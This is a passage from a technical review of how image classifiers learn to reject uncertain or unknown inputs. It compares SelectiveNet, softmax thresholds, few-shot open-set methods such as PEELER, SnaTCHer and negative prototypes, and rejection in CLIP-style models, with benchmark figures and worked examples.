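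(The exponential is one of several functions they allow.) The first term pushes r down on misnamed inputs, and the second pushes it up on all inputs. If the classifier has a probability ε of being wrong at x, the expected loss is smallest when

r(x) = ½ · ln(c/ε).

This is positive exactly when ε is less than c. Training a flexible enough rejector on enough data therefore produces Chow's rule without a hand-set threshold, although someone still has to choose c.

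The two-stage version did better than joint training in all three of their image tests. On CIFAR-100, its average penalty was 9.23%, compared with 14.99% for joint training and 10.40% for the better of two classifiers with an added reject class. On house numbers, the figures were 0.94%, 2.22% and 1.61%. Mao and colleagues note that the loss they used for joint training is hard to optimise, so a better loss might narrow the gap. Even so, the results are evidence against assuming that end-to-end training is always best. The comparison did not include a confidence threshold, so it doesn't show whether a learned rejector is better than one.

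### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, built a rejector into a deep network and trained the whole system end to end. A shared body processes the image, and three outputs use its features:

- the prediction output names the class;
- the selection output g gives a number between 0 and 1, with higher values in favour of answering;
- the auxiliary output also names the class, but only during training.

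The developer chooses a target coverage before training. For a batch of m images with classification losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_m, the selective loss is

(ℓ₁g₁ + … + ℓ_m g_m) / (g₁ + … + g_m) + λ · max(0, target − average g)².

The fraction is an average loss weighted by g, so the network can reduce it by lowering g on difficult images. The other term penalises the network if the average g drops below the target.

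Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. If g is 1 for all of them, the weighted average is 0.65. Setting g to 0 for the last image lowers the average to 0.2 and the coverage to 0.75. With a target of 0.8 and λ = 32, the value Geifman and El-Yaniv used, the penalty is 0.08, so rejecting the image reduces the total. With a target of 1, the penalty would be 2.0, and keeping the image would give a lower total.

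The auxiliary output has an ordinary loss that counts every image equally, and this loss made up half of the total loss in the experiments. Without the auxiliary output, the network would focus on part of the training set before it had learned useful basic features, and that might be the wrong part.

Geifman and El-Yaniv argue for joint training by comparing two students preparing for an exam that lets them choose five of ten questions. The student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than the one who studies all ten. Their plots of the embeddings fit this idea, since a network trained for 70% coverage kept the accepted images of different classes apart but mixed many of the rejected ones together.

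In the basic version, SelectiveNet answers when g is above 0.5. The resulting coverage differs from the developer's target. On CIFAR-10, a target of 70% produced 77.3% coverage on test images, and a target of 95% produced 91.0%. A softmax threshold chosen on the training images missed by more, with 60.2% coverage for a target of 70%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore added a calibration step. They run the network on a separate set of images, which need no labels, and replace the threshold of 0.5 with the value of g that gives the target coverage on that set. With 1,000 images, by their formula, the true coverage is within 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% probability, provided later images come from the same source. Like PROSER, SelectiveNet then uses a learned score with a calibrated threshold.

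The calibrated system made fewer errors than an ordinary network with a threshold on its highest softmax probability. At 80% coverage, selective error fell from 1.05% to 0.86% on CIFAR-10, from 0.61% to 0.53% on house numbers, and from 0.68% to 0.35% on photographs of cats and dogs. On CIFAR-10, this is about 15 fewer errors among 8,000 answered images.

### Keeping the network and replacing the rule

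SelectiveNet differs from an ordinary classifier in both its training and its rejection rule, so these results don't show which one caused the difference. Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects in *Towards Better Selective Classification*. They trained networks with learned selection mechanisms, then ignored those mechanisms and ranked the images by the highest softmax probability among the known classes. They set each rule's threshold to give the same coverage.

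SelectiveNet trains a separate accept-or-reject output, while Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training add an abstention output to the classifier. Deep Gamblers gives the network partial credit for the probability it assigns to abstention, and a developer sets how much. Self-Adaptive Training gradually mixes the network's own predictions into the training labels. When the predictions keep disagreeing with an image's label, the loss shifts weight from that label to abstention. These outputs train only on images of known classes, unlike the extra class in the previous section.

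The table shows selective error on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Each pair lists the error with the method's own selection mechanism first, then with the replacement. The plain classifier was trained in the ordinary way and used the softmax rule.

| Coverage | Plain classifier | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.32 | 13.77 | 13.49 | 13.58 |
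| 90% | 8.96 | 9.44 / 7.89 | 8.42 / 8.11 | 8.80 / 8.04 |
| 80% | 4.99 | 6.00 / 4.47 | 5.21 / 4.52 | 5.20 / 4.46 |
| 70% | 2.83 | 3.38 / 2.21 | 3.30 / 2.58 | 2.71 / 2.33 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.05 / 0.85 | 1.55 / 1.31 | 1.18 / 0.88 |

The replacement was better in every pair. At 80% coverage, the plain classifier also beat all three methods with their own mechanisms. For SelectiveNet at that coverage, the special training lowered the error from 4.99% to 4.47%, but using the selection output then raised it to 6.00%. Feng and colleagues attribute these methods' good results to a classifier that generalises better. The selection output has its own parameters, which can fail to generalise. They found images that SelectiveNet accepted despite a wrong, low-confidence prediction from its classifier, and others that it rejected despite a correct, high-confidence one.

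The pattern held on other datasets. With Self-Adaptive Training at 70% coverage, the replacement lowered the error from 4.89% to 3.52% on 101 kinds of food and from 21.34% to 20.70% on 196 kinds of car. On CIFAR-10, however, Deep Gamblers had a slightly lower error at 70% coverage with its own mechanism (0.30%) than with the replacement (0.43%). Errors on CIFAR-10 are so rare at this coverage that such differences are hard to interpret, as are SelectiveNet's original gains on that dataset.

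Changing the rejection rule cannot fix a badly trained network. When Feng and colleagues trained SelectiveNet for 10% coverage on ImageNet100, 99% of its answers were wrong under either rule, no better than guessing at random among 100 classes. They suspect that a low coverage target lets the network set g close to zero for most training images and so learn almost nothing from them.

These results don't contradict Cortes and colleagues, whose argument concerns classifiers that cannot represent the true probabilities. A deep network can represent very complicated functions, so its confidence may rank inputs well enough that a separate output adds little and can make its own errors.

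### A wider benchmark

In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tabular data. They divided each method's selective error by the error of always guessing the most common class, so they could average results across easy and hard datasets.

On tasks with more than two classes, the plain softmax threshold had a relative error of 0.127 at 70% coverage. An ensemble of ten networks did a little better, at 0.117, by averaging their highest softmax probabilities. SELE and REG, which train a second network to recognise where the classifier makes mistakes, did worst, at 0.217 and 0.256. Both train the classifier on only half of the training data and keep the other half for the second network, so a weaker classifier may explain part of the gap.

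The ensemble ranked first at every coverage, but at each one at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. The benchmark therefore shows that the advantages reported for learned mechanisms mostly disappear on a wider range of data, not that the softmax rule beats every learned mechanism. Calibration worked well for nearly all the methods, and coverage rarely fell more than five points short of its target.

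Pugnana and colleagues also checked which inputs the methods rejected in seven two-class tasks where one class was much rarer than the other. At 70% coverage, the rare class's share of the accepted inputs was less than half its share of all inputs for 11 of the 18 methods. For SelectiveNet, the ratio of these shares was 0.375, so if one loan applicant in five were a bad risk, bad risks would make up only 7.5% of the applications it accepted for a decision. Only two methods, both designed for unbalanced classes, avoided this effect. A method can therefore achieve a low selective error partly by rejecting one class more often, whether its rule is learned or hand-written.

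### Repairing the classifier's own scores

The softmax rule has failures of its own. Some very accurate image classifiers are poor at recognising their own mistakes. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to fix a broken confidence estimator*, tested whether a simple correction to the scores would help, using 84 networks already trained on ImageNet. They divide the highest logit by a measure of the size of all the logits,

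score = highest logit / (|z₁|^p + … + |z_K|^p)^(1/p),

where z₁ to z_K are the logits for the K classes. The developer tunes the single number p on labelled images that the network has not trained on.

In an invented example with p = 2, one image has logits of 20, 17 and 0, and another has logits of 4, 1.5 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the first image a higher top probability (0.95 against 0.91). The correction reverses the order, giving scores of 0.76 and 0.94, because the first image's second-highest logit is almost as large as its highest.

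Cattelan and Silva measured performance on a scale where 0 means the confidence score orders correct and incorrect answers perfectly and 1 means it orders them at random. The correction clearly improved results for 58 of the 84 networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network with unusually poor confidence scores, improved from 0.441 to 0.170. VGG16, an older network, got slightly worse, going from 0.184 to 0.202, so they recommend keeping the softmax score wherever the correction doesn't help on the held-out images. After the correction, a network's accuracy almost entirely determined how well it performed with rejection.

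Tuning p took fewer than 500 labelled images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A developer can get most of the benefit without retraining anything, so a learned rejector should have to beat the corrected score. Cattelan and Silva did not test learned rejectors directly.

The correction also helped with corrupted images, even though it was tuned on clean ones. A ResNet-50 network was right on 80.9% of clean images and 51.9% of moderately corrupted ones. To reach 80.9% accuracy on the corrupted images, it could answer 41.4% of them with the softmax score and 47.8% with the corrected one. The ordering therefore holds under corruption, but this doesn't show that a threshold set on clean images would still work, because the calculation picks the coverage that gives the required accuracy on the corrupted images themselves.

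### Misnamed inputs and unknowns together

The evidence so far concerns errors among known classes. SelectiveNet's selection output and the rejectors of Cortes and colleagues are trained without unknowns, so nothing in their training determines how they treat one. In the example with inputs along a line, if an unknown input lies at 50, the separate rule accepts it because it rejects only inputs below 4, and the classifier assigns it to class B. The confidence threshold also accepts it, because 50 is far from the boundary.

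Pugnana and colleagues tested an extreme case, images made of random pixels, on all 20 image datasets. No method rejected all of these images on every dataset. The best method on average was an ensemble that rejects an image when its probabilities are spread widely over the classes. It accepted 15% of the random images with thresholds set for 70% coverage of known images, and 46% with thresholds set for 99% coverage. The ensemble that had ranked first for errors among known classes accepted 22% and 70% at the same settings.

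On one dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the noise, while REG rejected all of it. REG had been among the worst methods at finding errors among known classes, so a ranking based on those errors doesn't hold for unknowns. For the same reason, the replacement experiment doesn't show whether the softmax rule would still beat a learned selection output if some inputs were unknown.

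A system that faces both problems has to accept the known inputs it would name correctly and reject everything else. This changes which score is best. Suppose 100 inputs consist of 60 known ones that the classifier names correctly, 15 known ones it misnames, and 25 unknowns. Score N ranks all the known inputs above all the unknowns but orders the known ones at random. Score E ranks the 60 correctly named inputs first, then the unknowns, then the misnamed inputs. In each case, the threshold accepts the top 60.

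| Score | AUROC, known against unknown | Wrong answers among 60 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1.00 | 12 on average |
| E | 0.80 | 0 |

AUROC is higher for N than for E, although E makes no mistakes, because E ranks misnamed inputs below unknowns. That ranking does no harm if the system should reject both. OpenAUC is 0.80 for both scores, and operational accuracy at each score's best threshold is 85% for both. These two measures treat misnaming a known input and rejecting it as equally bad, so E scores no higher on them for rejecting the 15 inputs that N would misname. If a wrong name is worse than a rejection, the evaluation should also include the share of accepted inputs that receive a wrong answer, counting every accepted unknown as wrong.

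A separate rejector can learn this combined task if its training data includes surrogate unknowns. No known class is correct for an unknown, so every classification of a surrogate counts as an error in the two-stage loss of Mao and colleagues. Training therefore lowers r on surrogates as well as on misclassified known inputs. How well the rejector handles real unknowns depends on the choice of surrogates, as it does when the whole network is trained on surrogates.

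## Learning to reject from a few examples per class

The rejectors described so far learn from many images of the classes they will later recognise. In a few-shot task, the system has only a few. In a 5-way 1-shot task, for example, it gets one labelled image for each of five classes and no examples of anything else. A rejector trained on those five images would only memorise them, and the next user will have five different classes. Researchers therefore train the system on other classes with plenty of images, so that it learns how to reject in any few-shot task.

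### Simulated tasks

Liu, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition using Meta-Learning*, train a network by making it solve one small invented task after another. Their images come from MiniImageNet, a set of 100 ImageNet classes with 600 small images each. They use 64 of the classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. A round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw ten of the 64 training classes at random. Five will be the known classes of this task and the other five its unknowns.
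2. Take K labelled images from each known class and average their embeddings to get the prototypes.
3. Take further images, the queries, from all ten classes.
4. Compute a loss from how the system handles the queries, and adjust the network to reduce it.

They repeat this 30,000 times. A class that is known in one round may be unknown in another, so the network can't succeed by memorising which classes to reject. They then test the network on 600 tasks drawn from the 20 classes it wasn't trained on.

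The left-out classes are surrogate unknowns, so they may not resemble the unknowns that the user encounters. The known classes raise the same concern, since the training helps only if the user's tasks resemble the simulated ones.

### PEELER

The method of Liu and colleagues, PEELER, keeps the familiar rule of rejecting a query when its highest class probability is below a threshold. What it learns is the embedding and the distances behind that probability. If d₁ to d_N are the distances from the query to the N prototypes, the probability of class k is

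p_k = e^(−d_k) / (e^(−d₁) + … + e^(−d_N)).

A known query of class y adds −log p_y to the loss, and an unknown query adds

λ · (p₁ log p₁ + … + p_N log p_N).

Like the entropic loss of Dhamija and colleagues, this second term favours equal probabilities for all the classes. PEELER also learns how to measure distance. A second network uses the labelled images of a class to estimate how much each dimension of the embedding should count, so the region around a prototype can be narrow in some directions and wide in others.

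With one image per class, PEELER reached an AUROC of 61.7%, compared with 58.9% for plain prototypes. With five images, the figures were 69.9% and 66.0%. Both gains are small, and 61.7% is not far above chance (50%). OpenMax did about as well as plain prototypes with one image (58.9%) and slightly better with five (67.5%).

Part of the problem is that softmax scores depend only on the differences between a query's distances to the class prototypes. A query at distances of 2, 4 and 4 from three prototypes gets a top probability of 0.79, and so does a query at 12, 14 and 14, though the second is much farther from every prototype.

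In one application, Liu and colleagues identified the frames of a video that do not show its main object, given one to three frames that do. Because there is only one known class, its probability is always 1, so they thresholded the distance to its prototype instead. With one labelled frame, their system misclassified an average of 5.9 frames per category, compared with 11.1 for an earlier method that also needed examples of irrelevant frames. With three labelled frames, the averages were 1.4 and 3.2, respectively.

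### SnaTCHer

*Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency* (Jeong, Choi and Kim, 2021) compared two hand-written thresholds on TieredImageNet, a larger set of 608 classes, using an ordinary prototype network trained only on known queries. With one image per class, thresholding the top probability gave an AUROC of 60.7%, while thresholding the distance to the nearest prototype gave 72.4%. PEELER, which was trained to reject unknowns, reached 65.2% in the same study. The distance threshold therefore beat a learned rejection method, although the comparison does not include PEELER with a distance score.

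Jeong and colleagues also object to the left-out classes. When they trained a network to be unsure about surrogates, the results depended heavily on whether the surrogates came from the classes closest to the prototypes or from those farthest away. (The number of left-out classes seems to matter less. Liu and colleagues varied it and saw only minor changes.) Their own method, SnaTCHer, uses no surrogates in training. It relies on a transformation T, a function that adjusts all the prototypes of a task in relation to one another so that the classes are easier to tell apart. For each query, the system

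1. finds the most similar class c;
2. makes a copy of the set of prototypes in which the query's embedding takes the place of the prototype of c;
3. applies T to the original set and to the copy;
4. adds up the distances between corresponding vectors in the two results, and rejects the query if the total exceeds a threshold η.

Replacing the prototype of class c with a query from that class should change the set little, while a query from an unknown class should change the whole set. If T leaves its input unchanged, the two sets differ only in the swapped vector, and the total is the distance from the query to the prototype. SnaTCHer therefore extends the plain distance rule. The table shows AUROC on TieredImageNet when T leaves its input unchanged and for three of the trained transformations tested.

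| Transformation | Distance, 1-shot | SnaTCHer, 1-shot | Distance, 5-shot | SnaTCHer, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 72.4 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| DeepSets | 65.8 | 68.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| FEAT | 69.4 | 74.3 | 77.6 | 82.0 |
| LTN | 69.8 | 75.0 | 76.2 | 80.8 |

SnaTCHer improves on distance with all three trained transformations, by up to about five points. But the transformations make distance less informative, so the first row is a fairer baseline. Compared with that row, the best versions gain a little under three points, and the DeepSets version loses several.

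Jeong and colleagues then took some of the queries from CUB, a collection of bird photographs. When the known classes came from TieredImageNet and the unknowns were birds, AUROC with one image per class rose to between 83% and 85%. They conclude that unknowns are easier to detect when they come from a different kind of data, but when the known classes were birds and the unknowns came from TieredImageNet, AUROC was only about 64%, no better than when both were birds. All these networks had trained on TieredImageNet, so detection may depend more on whether the known classes resemble the training classes than on whether the unknowns differ from the known ones.

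### A negative prototype for each task

Both methods require someone to choose a threshold. To examine how hard that choice is, Huang and colleagues simulated 45,000 tasks on MiniImageNet and found the best threshold for each. They used a baseline that combines PEELER's training with Dynamic, a few-shot method that adjusts the new prototypes using those of the training classes. The best thresholds varied widely between 0 and 1.

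Their alternative, task-adaptive negative envision, replaces the threshold with one more prototype. A trained network g generates it from the prototypes of the task's classes:

p⁻ = g(p₁, …, p_N).

For a query with embedding z, the similarity to this negative prototype serves as the threshold,

θ = cos(z, p⁻),

and the system rejects the query if

max_k cos(z, p_k) < θ.

The model chooses among N + 1 prototypes and rejects when the negative one is the most similar. The negative prototype changes with the task, and θ also changes with the query. The dummy output in PROSER has a similar role, but PROSER learns it for one fixed set of classes and then adds a bias calibrated on known images, whereas this model needs nothing set after training.

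Huang and colleagues tried several generators. The crudest takes the plain average of the class prototypes as the negative prototype, and the next passes that average through a small network. A third, ATT, first lets the classes influence each other through attention. It replaces each prototype with

p′_i = p_i + w_i1 · V p₁ + … + w_iN · V p_N,

where V is a learned matrix and the weights w_i1 to w_iN add up to one. The weights depend on how well p_i matches each of the other prototypes under two further learned matrices. ATT then averages the results and passes them through a small network. ATT-G has the same form, but the sum runs over the prototypes of the 64 training classes, and a learned filter first turns down the dimensions that seem irrelevant to the task. The negative prototype can then reflect what else lies in the neighbourhood of the new classes. SEMAN-G also uses word vectors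 for the names of the classes.

Each generator except the plain average can also produce several negative prototypes. The system then uses the highest of their similarities as θ. Huang and colleagues used five in most experiments.

Training again uses 18,000 simulated tasks and an ordinary classification loss, with unknown queries labeled N + 1. For the attention-based generators, a second loss treats each p′_i as a negative prototype for class i alone. It lowers the similarity of p′_i to queries of that class and raises its similarity to unknown queries.

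The tasks come in pairs, and the known queries of one are the unknown queries of the other. The network therefore has to accept or reject the same image depending on which classes are known in each task. For ATT-G on MiniImageNet, pairing the tasks raised accuracy on known queries from 66.3% to 68.1% and AUROC from 71.8% to 72.4%.

### The four inputs again

In the three-class example, no threshold could deal correctly with both Q and R. Suppose that a trained generator produces a negative prototype for those three classes, with these similarities to the four inputs:

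| Input | What it is | Highest class similarity | Similarity to negative prototype | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | known, class 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | class 1 (correct) |
| Q | unknown | 0.71 | 0.78 | reject (correct) |
| R | known, class 2, blurred | 0.55 | 0.40 | class 2 (correct) |
| S | unknown, a drawing | 0.45 | 0.35 | class 2 (false acceptance) |

The system now handles Q and R correctly, because Q has a strict threshold of 0.78 and R a lenient one of 0.40. But it now accepts S, which was an easy rejection at τ = 0.60. S doesn't closely resemble anything in the task, but it resembles class 2 more than it resembles the negative prototype.

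This kind of failure follows from the geometry. Comparing a query's cosines with p_k and p⁻ determines which side of a flat boundary the query falls on. The boundary passes through the origin, midway between the directions of p_k and p⁻, so exactly half of all possible directions lie on the side of p_k. A single negative prototype can therefore never reject more than half of all directions, wherever the generator puts it. A threshold of 0.60 accepts only directions within 53 degrees of some prototype, which are a minute share of the total in a space of several hundred dimensions. Real embeddings do not spread evenly over all directions, so the half is not an estimate of the error rate, and several negative prototypes can reject more directions than one. But the rule sets no limit on how dissimilar an accepted query may be from its class. It has to learn where unknowns lie from the simulated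 tasks, which contain no drawings.

### Gains over good and bad thresholds

To compare whole systems, Huang and colleagues used an F1 score averaged over the five known classes and the unknowns. Geng and colleagues advise against counting the unknowns as a class in this way, but the score does test the threshold along with the ranking. These are the results of the two threshold methods for 5-way 1-shot tasks on MiniImageNet:

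| Method | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEELER | 34.01 | 40.71 | 41.44 | 35.30 |
| Dynamic with PEELER's training | 38.19 | 45.34 | 44.10 | 30.95 |

And these are the results with negative prototypes:

| Generator | One negative prototype | Five |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 45.60 | – |
| Small network | 46.12 | 47.21 |
| ATT | 46.38 | 47.29 |
| ATT-G | 47.03 | 48.19 |
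| SEMAN-G | 47.95 | 50.10 |

ATT-G with five negative prototypes beats the stronger baseline by 17.2 points when the baseline uses its worst threshold, but by only 2.9 points when it uses its best. With one negative prototype, the lead over the best threshold is 1.7 points. Most of the 17.2-point gain comes from avoiding a bad threshold, which matters to someone who has no way to check one. But a developer who can simulate tasks for training can also simulate some for validation, and would then be unlikely to choose 0.9. Between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the baseline's score changes by little more than a point.

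The small gain may be an underestimate or an overestimate. The best of the four cut-offs is known only from the test results, so using it makes the baseline look better than it should. But the cut-offs are widely spaced, and 0.6 might have done better than any of them.

The plain average is the most instructive entry, since it needs no generator and still matches the best threshold (the difference of 0.26 is well within the margin of error). If the class prototypes all have length one, a query's similarity to their average p̄ is the mean of its class similarities divided by ‖p̄‖. The rule then accepts a query when

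highest similarity > mean similarity / ‖p̄‖.

A person could have written this rule by hand. It tests whether one class stands out from the rest, and adjusts the standard to how spread out the classes are. Most of the protection against a bad threshold seems to come from taking the reference point from the task itself. The learned generator adds a further 1.4 points with one negative prototype (for ATT-G) and 2.6 with five.

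These scores support adapting to each task less strongly than the wide spread of best thresholds suggests. Some of the spread must be chance, because a test task contains only 150 queries, and the threshold that works best for them may not suit the next 150. The F1 score that the baseline would reach if every task had its own best threshold would settle the question, but it is missing.

The problem may be worse when a system has to add new classes to many it already knows. Huang and colleagues tested this setting with 64 classes learned from plentiful images and five new ones learned from a single image each. ATT-G had an AUROC of 73.1%, and its accuracies on old and new classes averaged 65.5%. The corresponding figures for Dynamic were 67.6% and 60.9%. The researchers expect a manual threshold to be especially hard to choose in this setting, but they did not report F1 scores for thresholds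 there.

### Ranking, and the unknowns in the tests

Whether negative prototypes also rank the queries better, as measured by AUROC, depends on the dataset:

| Method | MiniImageNet, 1-shot | MiniImageNet, 5-shot | TieredImageNet, 1-shot | TieredImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEELER | 60.6 | 67.4 | 65.2 | 73.3 |
| SnaTCHer-T | 70.2 | 76.7 | 74.8 | 82.0 |
| SnaTCHer-L | 69.4 | 76.2 | 75.0 | 80.8 |
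| ATT-G | 72.4 | 79.9 | 73.4 | 81.6 |

(The letters after SnaTCHer stand for different transformations.) ATT-G is ahead on MiniImageNet, but SnaTCHer has the higher AUROC on TieredImageNet, by 1.5 points with one image per class and by 0.4 with five. SEMAN-G scores higher than ATT-G throughout, but it uses the names of the classes, so *Glocal Energy-based Learning for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (2023) leaves it out of its comparison.

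So the case for a negative prototype rests more on the boundary it provides than on better ranking. Huang and colleagues give no F1 scores for SnaTCHer, so readers can't tell from their results how a negative prototype compares with the best earlier score at a sensible threshold.

All of these tests draw the unknowns from other classes of the same dataset. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they have not studied images from other domains or images designed to deceive the system. S in the example is one of these unstudied cases. Their method outperformed the threshold methods as they varied the number of unknown classes from 5 to 15, but adding classes from the same source does not test how the method handles unknowns from a different one. The experiment with birds suggests that changing the source can raise or lower AUROC by ten points or more.

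Later methods have overtaken ATT-G on some measures. *Unlocking Transfer Learning for Open-World Few-Shot Recognition* (2024) reports that, among earlier systems, the energy-based method had the best AUROC but was less accurate than ATT-G at naming known queries. The paper's own approach adapts a pretrained network to the task at hand. One version uses no base training classes, yet it matched or beat the existing few-shot open-set methods on both datasets. Training on simulated tasks may therefore be less necessary than it seemed in 2020, at least when a good pretrained network is available.

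*One-Class Meta-Learning* (2021) uses another method that doesn't require leaving classes out. It trains a classifier to predict from a few examples whether a query belongs to one particular class, so the other classes in the task can supply the negative examples. Adding an ensemble of these classifiers to PEELER significantly improved its rejection of unknowns without changing its accuracy on known queries.

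### One learned vector for every task

A design that needs less computation learns a single vector for "unknown" and adds it to every task. Berti, Pasquale and Natale (2026) call this vector a garbage class. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* tests it on videos of human actions, with two recognition networks (SAFSAR and STRM) and five datasets. As with a negative prototype, the system rejects a video when the garbage class scores higher than every known class. The table gives AUROC for 5-way 5-shot tasks, first with a threshold on the network's ordinary class scores and then with the garbage class.

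| Dataset | SAFSAR, ordinary | SAFSAR, garbage class | STRM, ordinary | STRM, garbage class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving48 | 71.5 | 75.8 | 58.9 | 71.7 |
| SSv2 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 58.2 |
| NTURGBD | 91.4 | 89.4 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| HMDB51 | 81.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 78.9 |
| UCF101 | 98.0 | 81.9 | 86.8 | 93.4 |

The same technique gains 13 points in one case and loses 16 in another. Berti and colleagues describe a general decline in STRM's ability to reject unknowns, which is hard to reconcile with an AUROC that rose on four of five datasets. The decline in naming known actions is clearer, with STRM's accuracy falling from 65% to 43% on SSv2 and from 95% to 86% on NTURGBD. For SAFSAR, they suspect that the vector memorised the backgrounds of the training videos. On HMDB51 and UCF101, the network soon classified all its training examples correctly, after which training did little to push it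 towards learning anything more general.

This is evidence only against a fixed vector, since Berti and colleagues did not test generating a new vector for each task. It does show that a learned stand-in for the unknown can overfit to its training classes, and a generator trained on 64 classes runs some of the same risk.

The most reliable method in the benchmark, FR-Disc, learns a score instead. It subtracts the features of the nearest class from those of the query and passes the difference to a small network trained on accepted and rejected examples from simulated tasks. With SAFSAR, it had the highest AUROC on every dataset. The score still needs a threshold, which Berti and colleagues fixed at 0.5 for all datasets. With STRM on UCF101, the score had an AUROC of 93.6%, but only 63.5% of the decisions to accept or reject were correct. Because the test was evenly balanced, an AUROC that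 high means some threshold would have been right at least 82% of the time, so 0.5 was a poor choice here.

### Thresholds after few-shot training

*ProtoConNet* (Shi, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports how much can depend on the threshold for rejecting an image. The system, an entry in an image recognition contest, learns 374 classes of animals, food and objects from four images each. It trains a network to move each image's embedding towards the prototype of its class. It accepts images whose embeddings are close enough to a prototype and passes the rest to CLIP, a general image-text model, to name. The test adds 29 kinds of car as unknowns.

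| Threshold | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0023 | 0.0024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on images of unknown classes | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.7% | 74.7% |

Shi and colleagues call the score a similarity, but it behaves like a distance, since raising the threshold makes the system accept more unknowns. The threshold change of 0.0003 is an increase of 14%, so the system is less sensitive than the decimals suggest. Choosing a threshold is a bigger problem, because accuracy on known classes barely changed and overall accuracy fell only slightly. Someone watching either figure would not have noticed that the system was handling unknown images much worse.

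The known examples can still reveal something about unknowns if the system pretends not to know some of them. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PACO*, set thresholds this way for a related problem, in which images arrive one at a time and the system has to sort the unknown ones into new classes as it goes. For each labelled image, they compute the margin between its two highest class similarities. They then hide the image's true class and compute the margin again among the classes that remain. The first margin shows what a known image looks like, and the second what an unknown might. The threshold is the value of τ that maximises

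½ · (share of first margins ≥ τ + share of second margins < τ).

If P and R from the example were labelled images, their margins would be 0.41 and 0.22 with the true class present, and 0.11 and 0.04 with it hidden. Any τ above 0.11 and up to 0.22 separates the two groups, but also accepts Q, whose margin is 0.33. Hiding a class produces unknowns about as different from the known classes as those classes are from each other, and Q is much closer to them than that.

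Tang and colleagues use similar rehearsals for their other thresholds. To set the threshold for starting a new class, they replay the labelled images in random order as if every class were new. They also applied the calibrated rules to two older systems without retraining either network, which isolates the effect of the thresholds. Accuracy over known and new classes together rose by 0.4 points on birds and 1.3 on cars in one system, and by 2.7 and 2.9 points in the other. These gains are worthwhile for a procedure that takes seconds on these datasets, but they are much smaller than the lead of the full PACO system, which on cars was 15 points ahead of the better of the two. Much of that lead must come from the embedding, because PACO's accuracy on cars fell from 49.9% to 14.6% when they removed the part of the training that pushes classes apart.

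PACO's labelled sets contain between 942 and 31,860 images, so its results are not few-shot, and Tang and colleagues warn that the calibration becomes less stable when the set is extremely small. The current calibration fails with one image per class, because the image is its own prototype and its similarity to the true class is always 1. With five images per class, the system could exclude each image from its class prototype before measuring the margin. This would give 25 margins of each kind in a 5-way task, enough to set a rough threshold for the whole task. A separate threshold for each class would be based on only five margins of each kind. With so few, even the conformal method of counting scores cannot guarantee a false rejection rate below one in six without accepting everything.

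## Rejection by general-purpose vision-language models

Some systems need no example images of a class, only its name. The best known is CLIP, which consists of an image network and a text network trained together on a very large collection of captioned images, so that an image and a text describing it get similar embeddings. *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model classifies an image. The model inserts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class]", computes an embedding for each phrase, and chooses the class whose phrase embedding is most similar to the image's embedding. The phrase's embedding takes the place of a prototype, and a user can change the known classes by editing the list of names.

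*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) argues that CLIP still has unknowns, even though its training images cover most everyday things, because it compares each image with a finite list of class names. If a photograph shows a zebra and the list contains only "horse", "cow" and "dog", one of those three gets the highest similarity, however many zebras the training data contained. In this setting, an unknown is an image of anything that is not on the list.

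Miller and colleagues ran 50,000 ImageNet images through six models (CLIP, ALIGN, CoCa, ImageBind, SigLIP and LanguageBind). They classified each image once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name removed, so that every answer in the second run was a false acceptance. Even with the best score for each model, a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first run still accepted between 53% and 69% of the images whose name was missing (calculated from their figures). The test is hard because removing one breed of dog leaves more than a hundred others on the list.

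Developers often adapt these models to a new task by tuning them on unlabelled images, using the model's own answers as labels. This can make the problem worse. Qin and colleagues point out that if the list of class names omits some of the classes in those images, the model labels images from the missing classes with listed names and then trains on those wrong labels.

There are three main ways to make such a model reject an image:

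| Method | Who sets the boundary | What a user can adjust | Number to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on similarity | a person, or a procedure that a person chose | the threshold, the score, the list of names and their wording | the image's score |
| Added names for things outside the list | the person who picks the names, and the trained model that places them in the embedding space | which names to add, and how many | the image's similarity to every name |
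| Answer in words | the model's training, steered by the prompt | the prompt and the options offered | often none |

### A threshold on similarity

The highest softmax probability and entropy both work better here than the obvious choice, the highest cosine similarity. With CLIP, Miller and colleagues measured an AUROC of 72.2% for the highest cosine, 79.7% for the highest softmax probability and 80.2% for entropy, which is large when the probabilities are spread over many classes. Both alternatives also beat the cosine in the other four models that allowed the comparison. An unlisted image may resemble several classes about equally, as with the missing dwarf statues.

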